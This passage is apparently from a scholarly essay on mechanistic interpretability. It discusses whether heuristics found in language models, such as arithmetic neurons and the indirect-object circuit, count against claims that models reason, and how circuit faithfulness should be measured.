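In-context learning may be more than one thing in two ways. Researchers have used the name for two behavioural measures, few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference, and they have found several mechanisms behind few-shot accuracy alone. Only the use of one name for two measures clearly requires them to revise the construct.

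The conditions that justified dividing memory mostly hold for token-loss difference and few-shot learning. Removing induction heads and removing FV heads affect the two measures in roughly opposite ways, although the contrast in token-loss difference weakens in larger models. The results held across 12 models and on tasks that Yin and Steinhardt had not used to choose the heads. The measures also differ apart from the heads, since token-loss difference concerns any long text and few-shot learning concerns a task set by examples. Neither measure predicts the other well, because token-loss difference barely changes with model size once a model has induction heads, while few-shot learning improves greatly.

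Evaluators could have noticed that last difference without examining a model's internals. The ablations made it harder to dismiss as measurement error, because two noisy measures of the same ability should both get worse when researchers damage the parts responsible for it. Anyone who claims that one model is better at in-context learning than another now has to specify the measure.

Even if several mechanisms produce few-shot accuracy, evaluators can still mean the same thing by it, just as having two kidneys doesn't make two kinds of blood filtering. They can use few-shot accuracy to find out whether examples help a model, whether the help comes from FV heads, readers or both.

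Task recognition and task learning are a harder case because both abilities contribute to few-shot accuracy. They lead to different behaviour, so distinguishing them helps with prediction. Two models might both score 80 per cent on ordinary reviews, but if one relies on recognition, it will do badly when the labels are new or swapped. The evidence about mechanisms is less settled. Gao and Gao found largely separate routes for the examples and for word meaning, but Yang and colleagues divided the mechanisms differently, and Gibson and colleagues showed that one kind of circuit can serve both abilities.

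Evaluators can report recognition and learning separately before this is resolved. Gao and Gao's calculation of R and P requires only the label probabilities. Anyone who can obtain those can run a benchmark twice, once with the labels swapped, and see how much of a model's performance comes from the examples.

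## Whether finding heuristics shows that a model does not reason

Evaluators can divide in-context learning and still say that models have it. Some critics reach a harsher verdict about reasoning, because they think that models get right answers by the wrong kind of process. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, mention several of these critics, including Melanie Mitchell, who sees models as combining heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works for a limited set of cases. Applied to reasoning, the argument goes like this:

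1. A model reasons only if it reaches its answers by a general procedure, one that works the same way whatever the problem is about.
2. The process inside models is only a collection of narrow heuristics.
3. So models do not reason.

The argument defines reasoning by the process that produces an answer, so a model's good answers alone don't refute it. Someone who thinks the model reasons has to reject either that definition or the argument's description of the model's process.

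Millière and Buckner (2026) compare several definitions of reasoning in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The most demanding, from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, requires a reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion. If models have no beliefs or similar attitudes, they fail this test whatever their circuits do. Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular content from those that don't. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the content, while inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" works for any P and Q. Buckner's own definition is the most permissive. It requires procedures that generalise and respond to the structure of a problem, but they need not be logical rules, and some heuristics qualify. Anyone who accepts Buckner's definition will reject the first premise, so the argument is most interesting on a definition like Shea's, which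 models might or might not meet.

### Neurons that do arithmetic

The best-known evidence that models use heuristics comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether four models had learned a general algorithm, like the column addition children learn, or had memorised the answers. The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

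Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the parts of the model that mattered for arithmetic. They gave it a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if this made the first answer, 158, less probable or the second, 38, more probable. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the middle and late layers then produced the answer. When the researchers kept this circuit and replaced the activity of everything else with its average, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

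They then examined the MLPs' neurons, the individual units whose activity determines what an MLP adds to the residual stream. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to do the arithmetic. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and found that many responded to simple patterns. Some neurons were active when one of the numbers fell within a certain range, and others when the first number was even. One was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic.

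No single heuristic gives the answer, but several can do so together. The total score that these neurons give to a possible answer r is

$$s(r) = \sum_n a_n\,v_n(r)$$

where aₙ is the activity of neuron n on this problem and vₙ(r) is how strongly that neuron promotes r when active. Suppose that on 226 − 68 one neuron adds 2 to the score of every number from 150 to 159, and another adds 2 to every number ending in 8. Then 158 scores 4 and no other number scores more than 2. Real neurons are less tidy, and the model uses many more of them.

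Ablation showed that the heuristics contribute to the answers. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because other heuristics also made the right answer more likely. In Pythia, disabling just 25 relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, even at the earliest stage of training tested. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

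### Dials and approximate sums

Two other accounts of addition make the same kind of process look more systematic. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Beckmann and Queloz describe one mechanism that estimated the sum at about 92, and others that computed its last digit, 5, and its last two digits, 95. None of these mechanisms is a complete method of addition, but together they produce 95.

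*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively. The paper found that each model represents a number by its size and by its position on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 17 and 27 are at the same position on the 10-dial but not on the 100-dial. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each dial. On the 10-dial, 17 is at 7 and 25 is at 5, so their sum is at 12, which is the same position as 2, the last digit of 42.

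To check that the models use these dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark had GPT-J do one sum while they replaced its activity for the first number with what the dials predicted for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by up to 7.21, nearly as much as inserting the real activity did (8.34). A polynomial fit with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. They also found that MLPs in the middle layers build a representation of the sum and that later MLPs turn it into an answer. But they could not show exactly how the MLPs combine the two numbers. They suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity such as

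$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

where the two θs are the numbers' angles on a dial.

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the same models seem to add by a bag of heuristics and by an elegant algorithm. The studies disagree partly about how to describe what the models do. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons respond periodically to the two numbers and their sum, with the same periods as the dials. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 can therefore be described as a heuristic on its own or as part of a dial together with its neighbours. Column addition can also be described in both ways, since a child who uses it combines memorised facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15, by a rule for carrying.

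However, the disagreement is about more than wording. Nikankin and colleagues had argued, contrary to an earlier study, that periodic features were just one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the dials may be one method among several, and the dial representation of the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

Evidence that models reuse the same parts for different subjects would be a stronger reason not to call the process narrow. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a set of neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that helps with sums, days of the week and months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers changed the model's internal representation of the sum,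 its answer changed to the corresponding month. They had to amplify that representation to many times its natural strength, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model normally depends on it. Still, a procedure that works on both months and plain numbers is closer to Shea's content-independent kind than a rule about results between 150 and 180 is.

These findings come from older or smaller models that answered in a single step. GPT-J dates from 2021, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku as a lightweight model. Nikankin and colleagues note that their four models read a number such as 226 as one token, and that models which read each digit separately might add differently. The strongest models of 2026 are reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and their developers keep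 many details of how they work secret. Anyone who says that these models also run on narrow heuristics is extrapolating from weaker ones.

### The argument that transformers cannot reason

Some critics don't rely on any particular circuit. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning, which describe thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion, don't fit what transformers do. In mathematical terms, a language model is a Markov kernel, a rule that turns a limited stretch of text into probabilities for the next token.

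Højer considers what reasoning would have to mean for such a system. Its predictions should stay nearly the same when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic. It should also follow rules of inference. If y follows from x by a rule r, the model should satisfy

$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1-\delta_r$$

where κ is the probability the model gives to y after reading x, and δ is a small allowance for error. Training doesn't enforce either condition, because it rewards the model only for matching the text it sees. Højer concludes that when a model seems logical, it is reproducing regularities in its training data. Researchers should therefore speak of "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data, and not of "reasoning", which has misleading psychological connotations.

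This argument helps explain why rewording a problem can change a model's answer. But the Markov description is too general to rule out reasoning, since it fits any device with a finite memory whose next step depends only on its current state, including a conventional program that proves theorems by applying logical rules. A model may also learn something that its training didn't guarantee. For example, the small transformer trained on clock arithmetic learned a general method that nobody had given it.

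Højer also says that if a model did well on both conditions, this would show only that its predictions were stable. That makes it hard to see what evidence could show that a model reasons. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro similarly challenges critics to state in advance what result would change their minds, and to accept the same result as evidence in a human or an animal. Gilestro thinks objecting to how a system produces its answers can be legitimate, but the objection becomes suspect when critics raise it against every success, whatever the mechanism turns out to be. This criticism doesn't apply to Nikankin and colleagues' work, because they could have found a column-addition algorithm and didn't.

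### Debunking by fragility and by causal history

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of debunking claims about the mental capacities of language models. One appeals to fragility. If a model really had a capacity, it should succeed across the tasks for which that capacity is enough, so failing a slightly altered task is a reason to doubt that it has the capacity. For example, in a well-known riddle, a car crash kills a boy's father, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Many models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash.

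Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. That is fair, but a model that answers "mother" to both the original riddle and the altered one probably didn't work out the answer to either. Its success on the original is therefore no evidence of reasoning, though the model may reason elsewhere.

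The other strategy appeals to causal history, which includes how developers trained the model and how it produces its outputs. Critics say, for example, that a model's answers come from predicting the next token, so there is no need to mention reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this works only if the explanation is incompatible with the claim that the model reasons and is also the better explanation. "It predicts the next token" usually meets neither condition. Predicting what comes after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a reasoning task. And because next-token prediction fits every possible output, we can't use it to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

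Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, similarly object to calling a model "just" a next-token predictor. By the same logic, evolution made humans "just next-child producers". A simple training objective can produce a complicated system. They also ask critics who claim that models only reproduce what they have memorised to show how far a model relies on memory and why that is incompatible with cognition, since people also draw on memory in tasks meant to test reasoning.

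These replies work well against slogans but less well against Nikankin and colleagues, who give a specific account of the process. If a model could subtract only when the result lay between 150 and 180, its mechanism would count against the claim that it can subtract, because it would predict errors on other subtractions. Grzankowski and colleagues allow for this when they distinguish the uninformative fact that a model predicts tokens from the hypothesis that it matches superficial patterns, which predicts fragile performance.

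### Heuristics in people and mixed mechanisms in models

If any use of heuristics ruled out reasoning, people wouldn't reason either. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people more often accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. People also find it easier to test a rule about under-age drinking than a rule with the same logic about letters and numbers. Language models show both effects. A definition of reasoning that excludes humans is a poor account of what anyone means by the word, so these results count against versions of the first premise on which any use of heuristics rules out reasoning.

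A critic can answer that people have heuristics and a general procedure, whereas models have only heuristics. This makes the second premise the important one, and Beckmann and Queloz give the most detailed case against it. They describe three tiers of understanding, each of which depends on a different kind of internal structure:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Anthropic found a feature in one Claude model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
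- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and can keep track of changes. A small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept a record of which pieces were where, and altering that record changed which moves it made.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Their main example is the transformer that learned clock arithmetic.

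Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of memorised text, shortcuts and general circuits, all operating at once with little central control. They don't claim that models always work at the highest tier they can reach. Even the Othello model used local rules alongside its record of the board. In one experiment, researchers measured how much small changes to different weights affected performance on average across many inputs. Removing the weights that had little effect impaired verbatim recall but largely preserved logical reasoning. This suggests that at least some of the weights a model uses for reasoning are separate from those it uses for recitation.

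If this picture is right, finding a heuristic in a model doesn't show that the model has nothing else. But even if the model also has a general circuit, a heuristic may override it. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument containing the statement "all vegetations are institutions" than one containing "all apples are edible fruits". Beckmann and Queloz therefore conclude that models have some understanding but don't deserve the trust we give to people, who can notice a misleading heuristic and override it. The experiments on believable conclusions show that people often fail to do this, so the difference is probably one of degree.

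### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* discusses the unit distance problem, which a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved in May. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the model reasoned as a human would, without using Lean, a program that checks proofs.

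Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who has long worked on AI planning, accepts that such models achieve remarkable results but does not accept that they do so by reasoning. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that they do "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, writing out intermediate steps is like mumbling to jog one's memory, in that the words may help the model retrieve something useful without describing how it reaches the answer. Kambhampati also points out that some AI systems use ordinary software to guide the model and check its work. When a proof checker catches the errors, the ability to produce correct proofs belongs to the model and the checker together, as in the calculator case.

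The new proofs refute any inference from the arithmetic heuristics that language models could never do original mathematics. They don't directly refute the eliminative argument, which concerns the process rather than the result, but they make it harder to call the process narrow. A model can't have stored the answer to an open problem, so to write a valid proof it has to choose steps that follow from one another in a combination nobody has written before. If it does this by retrieval, it must retrieve methods that suit the new problem and fit them together correctly. That is close to the general, structure-sensitive procedure that Buckner's definition requires.

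A process can also have properties that its parts lack. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right with a probability of 0.99. If it never checks its work, it completes the proof only about 13 per cent of the time. Now suppose that it notices 90 per cent of its errors, never rejects a correct step, and tries again whenever it notices an error. Let p be the chance that an attempt at a step is right and c the chance that the model notices an error. The chance that it ends up with the right step is then

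$$q = p + (1-p)\,c\,q, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,c}$$

Here q is about 0.999, and the model completes the proof about 82 per cent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and real proofs need good ideas as well as correct steps. But the example shows how fallible heuristics for proposing and checking steps could combine into a fairly reliable method. Whether that method counts as reasoning would depend on how the steps combine, not on whether each one comes from a heuristic.

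This explanation assumes that the intermediate steps contribute to the answer, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Quanta Magazine reports one study in which 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps had little effect on answers to mathematics questions. In another, a model did as well on a formal task when researchers replaced its correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones. In a third, strings of dots worked in place of written steps. These studies show that we can't treat the text as a faithful record of the process, but a multi-step process may still take place, because a model may use the extra tokens for computation that the words don't describe. In the first study, many steps did affect the answer. Most of this research used smaller open models, and Bubeck says that newer models don't have the problems that earlier critics reported.

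OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought for the unit distance problem, so outsiders can't easily check whether the model followed the steps in the summary. The proof is strong evidence that the model can construct valid new arguments in mathematics, and much weaker evidence that it did so by following those steps. A critic who uses Boghossian's definition can still deny that the model reasoned. But that denial rests on the view that models lack the right attitudes, so finding arithmetic heuristics doesn't strengthen it.

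### When a heuristic debunks a capability

A heuristic is a reason to reject a claim about what a model can do if we would expect the heuristic to fail in cases the claim covers. Suppose a model answers the standard surgeon riddle using a stored association between that riddle and "mother". This association counts against the claim that the model can work out family relationships from a description, because we would expect the model to fail when the description changes. It doesn't count against the narrower claim that the model can solve the standard riddle.

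The extent of the predicted failure also matters. A model that judges most syllogisms correctly but rejects some valid ones with absurd premises has a limited or unreliable ability to judge validity. Evaluators should then narrow the claim or report where the model is unreliable. They would have reason to drop the claim if the model succeeded only when logic and believability agreed, because the believability heuristic would then explain every success. Researchers also need to check whether the heuristic is overriding a general circuit, because it would then be masking an ability the model has.

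Some heuristics give no reason to expect failures within the range. For example, one set of neurons might always get the approximate size of a sum right, while another always gets its last digit right. If the approximation is close enough to leave only one candidate, the model will add correctly every time. Denying that this is addition because people add differently would be mechanistic chauvinism.

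Nikankin and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They compared 50 problems that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model got right with 50 that it got wrong, to see whether the heuristics explained the errors. They had suspected that too few heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong, but more applied to those than to the problems it got right. The heuristics promoted the right answer only slightly less strongly when the model failed. So the heuristics help explain how the model gets its answers, but they are not yet a good guide to which of these problems it will get wrong.

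The heuristics are more informative about how the model adds larger numbers. Llama 3 has a separate token for each number only up to about 1,000, and a neuron that promotes the tokens from 150 to 180 can't by itself produce a seven-digit answer. The model would also need a way to split the numbers, add the pieces and carry between them. Unless researchers find such a mechanism, or the model passes tests on long sums, the heuristics are a good reason to doubt that it can add arbitrarily long numbers, but not to doubt that it can add small ones.

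## How much of the behaviour a mechanism must explain

On its own, Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance. Realists need figures like this to show that a mechanism they have found produces more than a small part of the behaviour, and critics who claim that a model has only heuristics need them to show that nothing else produces a large part. But a high percentage can be weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how researchers calculate it and on what the rest of the model can do.

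### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually judge a circuit by three properties. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces when they disable everything else:

$$F(C) = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here s(M) is the full model's score, s(C) is the score of the circuit alone, and s(∅) is the baseline score when researchers disable everything, including the circuit.

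A circuit is complete if it includes every part that contributes to the performance. To look for missing parts, researchers disable the circuit and run the rest of the model. If the rest still beats the baseline, the circuit is incomplete. If performance falls to the baseline, the circuit may still be incomplete, since disabling a single indispensable head could have the same effect. A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts. Without this requirement, the best circuit would always be the whole model, which is perfectly faithful and complete but explains nothing.

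Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, the baseline is 20 per cent, and a circuit alone scores 68 per cent. The circuit's faithfulness is (68 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.8. If the model still scores 50 per cent when researchers disable only the circuit, then half of its gain over the baseline, (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), survives without the circuit.

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the full model gets 60 more right than the baseline. If the circuit alone can answer 48 of those 60 and the rest of the model can answer 30, the circuit is nearly sufficient for the performance but far from necessary. The two shares, 80% and 50%, add up to 130%, so there must be at least 18 questions that either could answer.

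A realist could fairly say that this circuit realizes much of the capability in this model, but not that a model without the circuit would lack the capability. A critic who showed that the circuit was a lookup table could not rule out a general method either, because one might produce the other half of the model's performance. A complete explanation therefore matters more for showing that a capability is not real than for showing that it is. Researchers can establish that a model has a general method by finding one that contributes to its answers, but they can rule one out only by accounting for everything else that contributes.

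### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a set of attention heads, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. They measured the difference between the logits for the right and wrong names, where logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The circuit's difference was 87 per cent of the full model's.

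Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much this figure depends on the method. To disable the rest of the model, Kevin Wang's group had replaced the activity of whole components with its average on similar sentences containing three different names. When Miller and colleagues disabled individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, presumably because it left out parts that work against that name. The score fell when they used activity from another sentence instead of an average, and also when they disabled components at every position in the sentence.

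A circuit's score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Dividing first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. Kevin Wang's group averaged first, which gives the lower figure for their circuit too. Their circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero.

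Some of these choices change what the circuit must explain. If researchers replace activity outside the circuit with zeros, they destroy the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that compute it. If they use averages from similar sentences, that information survives, and the circuit only needs the parts that select between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the way researchers disable the rest of a model partly defines the task they are explaining.

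Miller and colleagues supported this with tiny transformers whose weights researchers had written to carry out a known program. In an earlier test, three automated methods had failed to recover the correct circuits. But that test defined "correct" by what a model needs when researchers set activity to zero, while the methods searched by swapping in activity from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. A faithfulness score can therefore be informative if researchers say exactly what they disabled and how.

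Comparing a circuit with random components isn't enough to show that the circuit does what researchers think. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they took on other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have been storing individual answers, and the model apparently needed a constant signal from them.

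### Several circuits for one behaviour

If two very different circuits are equally faithful, researchers can't call either one the mechanism just because it scores well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this problem in networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed this function perfectly, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations per circuit. For instance, a network might check that at least one input is true but not both, or it might check separately for each input being true alone.

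Larger networks had more such explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. But the toy task, "exclusive or", has only four possible inputs, so no new input could distinguish between circuits that get all four right. A language model can be given endless new inputs, which researchers can use to test rival circuits.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 by penalising their search for reusing connections it had already found. Two circuits for the indirect-object task each chose the right name every time, although they shared only 96 of 2,351 connections. Disabling either one reduced the rest of the model to about 46 per cent accuracy, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. So both circuits passed the usual tests. Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks for circuit discovery assume a single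 right answer. Some reward a method for recovering a circuit that researchers specified in advance, and others, such as MIB (2025), reward it for preserving performance with as few parts as possible.

Their other results suggest that the circuits were less independent than this. In 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone gave more than 90 per cent accuracy. Three of them, forming a single path through one MLP and one attention head, gave 86.7 per cent. Counting shared connections treats every connection as equally important, so it can hide a small common core that produces most of the accuracy.

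Chen and colleagues reply that no part of this core is indispensable. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent, though removing two or more cut it to about 31 per cent. When they banned all three from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good ones after splitting the sentences by whether the right name came first or second. These circuits may perform an easier task than the original, because a circuit that always picks the second name would get every sentence of one type right without identifying the indirect object.

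Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can look different and still compute the same thing. They had five Pythia models copy a word that had followed a sequence of random words earlier in the prompt, and extracted 75 circuits using words of different frequencies. Pairs of circuits from different frequency groups shared on average 37 to 76 per cent of their connections, depending on the model. But connections found only for one group improved copying in the other groups almost as much as in that group. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search itself.

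In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes this interpretation. European Union rules require companies to document the logic of high-risk AI systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would describe the same circuit. Mahale combined seven kinds of reasonable choice in 15,840 ways, which produced 7,561 usable circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. A typical pair shared only 4 per cent of its connections. About 48 per cent of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44 per cent mainly in late ones. The sentences on which they succeeded overlapped hardly more than they would by chance.

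This is a good reason to distrust a report based on one set of choices, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from about 51 to 95 per cent depending on circuit size. Circuits that are right about half the time may disagree just because they are poor. The choices also included different ways of disabling the model, which can change the task. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and required their circuits to perform well, so their results better show whether good circuits for the same task differ in what they compute. However, they studied copying, and nobody has shown that broader abilities behave the same way.

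### Relevance, role and organisation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish three things researchers need to establish about a mechanism's parts. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, which Craver's test of manipulability is designed to detect. Its causal role is the operation it performs. The mechanism's organisation is how these roles depend on one another. Faithfulness scores are mostly evidence of causal relevance.

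Experiments on zebra finches show that a brain region's effect on a behaviour can mislead researchers about the region's role. Suddenly silencing one region immediately disrupts a finch's song. If researchers permanently destroy the region instead, the song deteriorates but later recovers, so the region can't be indispensable for singing. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself does.

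Ablation can also understate what a part does. When researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the model sometimes compensate within the same run (self-repair). The indirect-object circuit has backup name movers that do little until researchers disable the main ones. In the worked example, the model's 50 per cent score without the circuit might therefore come from a second method that was always running, or from a backup that took over. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by measuring how much the other parts contribute when the circuit is intact. In either case, the model can do part of the task without the circuit, but only a method that was already running helps to explain its ordinary answers.

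Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a part's role by stating what operation it performs and predicting what should and shouldn't change when researchers interfere with it. If a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, redirecting its attention from Mary to John should make John more probable without affecting whether the model predicts a name at all.

Finding how a mechanism is organised requires combining interventions. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has planned, activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. Apparently either side could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

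A circuit can produce the same answers as a model without reproducing the steps the model takes to reach them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a match in outputs "behavioural faithfulness". They reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose intermediate steps also match the model's activity at each layer. The distinction matters most for claims about how a model reaches its answers, such as whether it plans a rhyme in advance.

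### What should count as enough

The simplest standard would be a fixed share of performance, such as a faithfulness of 0.8. Apart from the problems of measurement, any such threshold is arbitrary, and an average can hide what the circuit leaves out. Suppose a reasoning benchmark contains 80 questions about family relationships and 20 about physical objects, and a model answers them all correctly. With a baseline of zero, a circuit that correctly answers every family question and no others has a faithfulness of 0.8, and so does a circuit that correctly answers 80% of each kind. Only the second could plausibly be a mechanism for reasoning in general.

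A better standard is that a mechanism should explain the varied tasks that the construct names. In another experiment, Yavuz asked three small models questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer. In most cases, the model then gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one. The same neurons had similar effects when Yavuz reworded the question, but much weaker effects on other two-step questions. They may help to explain how a model answers one question, but they aren't a mechanism for two-step reasoning.

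Several circuits could together cover a composite construct, so coverage shouldn't require a single circuit to explain every task. But evaluators need to list the tasks in advance, or a realist could narrow the construct until it fits whatever circuit researchers have found.

An explanation should also predict a model's errors. Suppose a model and a circuit each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The circuit's faithfulness, measured by accuracy, is 1, but if the two fail on entirely different questions, they agree on only 60. A circuit that fails where the model fails is more likely to work the same way. Errors also help to choose between rival circuits, since two circuits that make different mistakes can't both predict the model's mistakes perfectly. This standard is demanding, and the arithmetic heuristics met it only poorly.

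The last standard is whether the mechanism explains differences between models. It should apply only to claims that one model has more of a capability than another.

When researchers claim that a mechanism shows a capability in one model is real, how much of the behaviour it explains and how well it predicts the model's errors should count for more than a high faithfulness score. A mechanism doesn't have to be unique to meet these standards. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only needs to help people predict or control a system, so several explanations can be acceptable. This is reasonable when two circuits follow the same general procedure through different connections, but less so when one follows a general procedure and the other relies on memorised answers, because they support opposite conclusions about whether the capability is real. Researchers should then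 look for inputs on which the two circuits would give different answers.

### How induction heads measure up

Induction heads explain a model's behaviour best when the claim is about literal copying. In the four larger models that Makou and colleagues tested, the copying circuits reproduced at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy. Disabling a circuit reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero in all five models. The connected pair of a previous-token head and an induction head was almost entirely within the part of the circuit common to every word-frequency group. But in the largest model, that common part alone recovered only about 14 per cent of the circuit's accuracy, and the whole circuit had more than 2,000 connections. The standard pair of heads is therefore an important part of the copying mechanism, but not all of it.

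Induction heads explain copying well, but not in-context learning as evaluators usually understand it, since few-shot accuracy in larger models depends more on function vector (FV) heads than on induction heads. The heads that Gao and Gao call readers might extend what induction can explain, but researchers have tested them only on sorting sentences into two classes.

The induction rule predicts some errors, such as the "Mrs Dursley" mistake, but not others. It applies equally to rare and common words, yet the smallest model that Makou and colleagues tested copied 67 per cent of words correctly in the most common group and only 30 per cent in the rarest. To predict these failures, researchers would also need to know how well the induction heads recognise and copy particular words.

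Differences between models are even harder to explain, except between those with and without induction heads. The four larger models copied at least 93 per cent of words correctly in every frequency group, but the smallest model did much worse even though it also had a copying circuit. An evaluator therefore can't predict how well a model will copy just by finding induction heads in it. Researchers might explain the gap by measuring how reliably the heads find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. They could then correct the heads' attention in the smallest model and see how much the gap shrinks.

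## Inferring a cognitive process from internal activity

Finding induction heads in a model shows that it has parts that can copy, but not that it is copying when it answers a particular question. To tell whether a process is under way, researchers often look for internal activity they associate with it. Neuroscientists made this kind of inference about brains long before anyone applied it to language models, and they have worked out fairly precisely when it fails.

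### Reverse inference in brain imaging

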